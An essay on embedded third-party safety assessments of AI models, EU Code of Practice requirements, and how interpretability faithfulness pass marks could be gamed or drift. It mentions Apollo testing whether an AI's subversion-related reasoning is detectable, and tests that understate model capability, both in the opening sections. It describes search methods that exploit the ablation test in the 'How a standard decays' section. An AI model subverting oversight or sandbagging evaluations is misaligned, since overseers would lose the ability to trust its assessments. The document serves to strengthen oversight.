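OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI decides on requests for more access, may ask for redactions, and bars publication of results on models it uses only internally. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

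Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a larger, four-month project with six people. One of the project's questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

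Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so it is the natural candidate to check a faithfulness claim. However, OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the whole programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

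None of these arrangements appears to set a faithfulness threshold or let an assessor block a release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. OpenAI wrote its own expectations for assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that these include time to fix problems before publication.

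The European Union comes closer to requiring a written justification. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. In that chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask signatories to define measurable risk tiers and to add a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for problems such as tests that understate what a model can do and safeguards that people get around.

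The chapter gives no number or formula for the margin and sets no faithfulness threshold. It does require the developer to send the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop being valid. The eight entries would fit into this report with little change. Samwald and colleagues also say evaluators should have access to a model's activations where appropriate. Without that access, nobody could recalculate a circuit's score.

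The Code lets the developer decide whether to proceed. The AI Act gives the Commission power to restrict or withdraw a model, but this differs from advance approval, where the company must make its case before anyone is exposed to the product.

Technical standards bodies such as ISO, CEN and CENELEC in Europe, and NIST in the US would be well placed to define the score itself. None is known to have published a faithfulness threshold. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use, covers the conditions under which evaluators work, so evaluators could use it to document who checked a claim but not whether the claim passed.

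Until a regulator takes responsibility for pass marks, developers could divide the work with an outside assessor. The developer would write the claim and define the acceptable loss. The assessor would agree to the pass mark before seeing any scores, keep the test prompts, run the test and publish the result, whether the claim passed or failed. The malware example would need 622 prompts per attempt, which is a small job even for a six-week pilot.

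### How a standard decays

The most predictable problem is that once a company's permissions depend on reaching 95%, its researchers will look for search methods that reach it, and some of those methods will do so by exploiting the test. Testing on fresh prompts that the reviewer keeps private prevents the simplest exploit, which is fitting a circuit to the particular test prompts. It doesn't help if the search method exploits the ablation itself, because the same trick will work on new prompts.

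The reviewer therefore also needs to remeasure the floor whenever the search method changes. Suppose a new method gets 93% on shuffled labels in the malware example. The 95% mark would then be only 2 points above the floor, out of a possible 7, and the rule of keeping half the range would raise the mark to 96.5%. A second score that the search did not optimise, such as agreement on the model's errors or under another kind of ablation, gives further protection. So does the stability check in Barez and colleagues' framework, which tests whether a finding holds under new random seeds, different settings and paraphrased prompts.

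Standards can also loosen until they match what teams can achieve. If no circuit gets above 90%, people will start to say that 95% was unrealistic. A team should be able to lower the mark only if the reason behind it changes. For example, the team might show that the output filter now blocks 99% of harmful answers instead of 98%, which would double the acceptable loss. The new mark should apply only to later claims.

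Samwald and colleagues set a similar rule for a developer's overall safety framework. Every update needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why, and the developer must reassess the framework at least every 12 months. For its most capable models, it must usually also update its report to the AI Office every six months. A scheduled review can tighten a mark as well as loosen it. Review dates are most useful if an unreviewed document expires, since a busy team will otherwise leave the old mark in place.

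A slower kind of decay, similar to biocreep, happens when researchers test a new explanation against an old one. Suppose a circuit agrees with the model on 95% of prompts, a simplified circuit agrees with the first on 95%, and a third agrees with the second on 95%. Each step looks acceptable, but the third circuit might agree with the model on only 85%. Researchers can easily avoid this by scoring every circuit directly against the original model, which is still available. If the developer has changed the model since, the right baseline is the version now in use.

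The European Code has a related safeguard for whole models. A developer can skip some of the work for a new model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference must itself have been through a full assessment, so developers can't justify a series of models by comparing each one only with the model before it. The safeguard has one gap, because a model already on the market when the chapter came out can serve as a reference without that assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

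These countermeasures protect the mark from drifting, but only later failures can show whether it was right. In the malware example, the developer would record every quarterly test and note whether refusals had weakened while the circuit stayed the same. It should also record near misses, such as when a refusal fails but the filter catches the answer. Samwald and colleagues treat serious incidents and near misses as possible grounds for updating a model's safety justification.

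A single developer will learn slowly this way. Four quarterly tests without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 53%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 tests without a failure, or nearly 15 years. If 15 developers used the same kind of claim and pooled their results, they would have 60 tests after one year, although differences between their models would make the pooled figure less certain. Sharing a format is therefore practical even if each developer derives its own pass mark.
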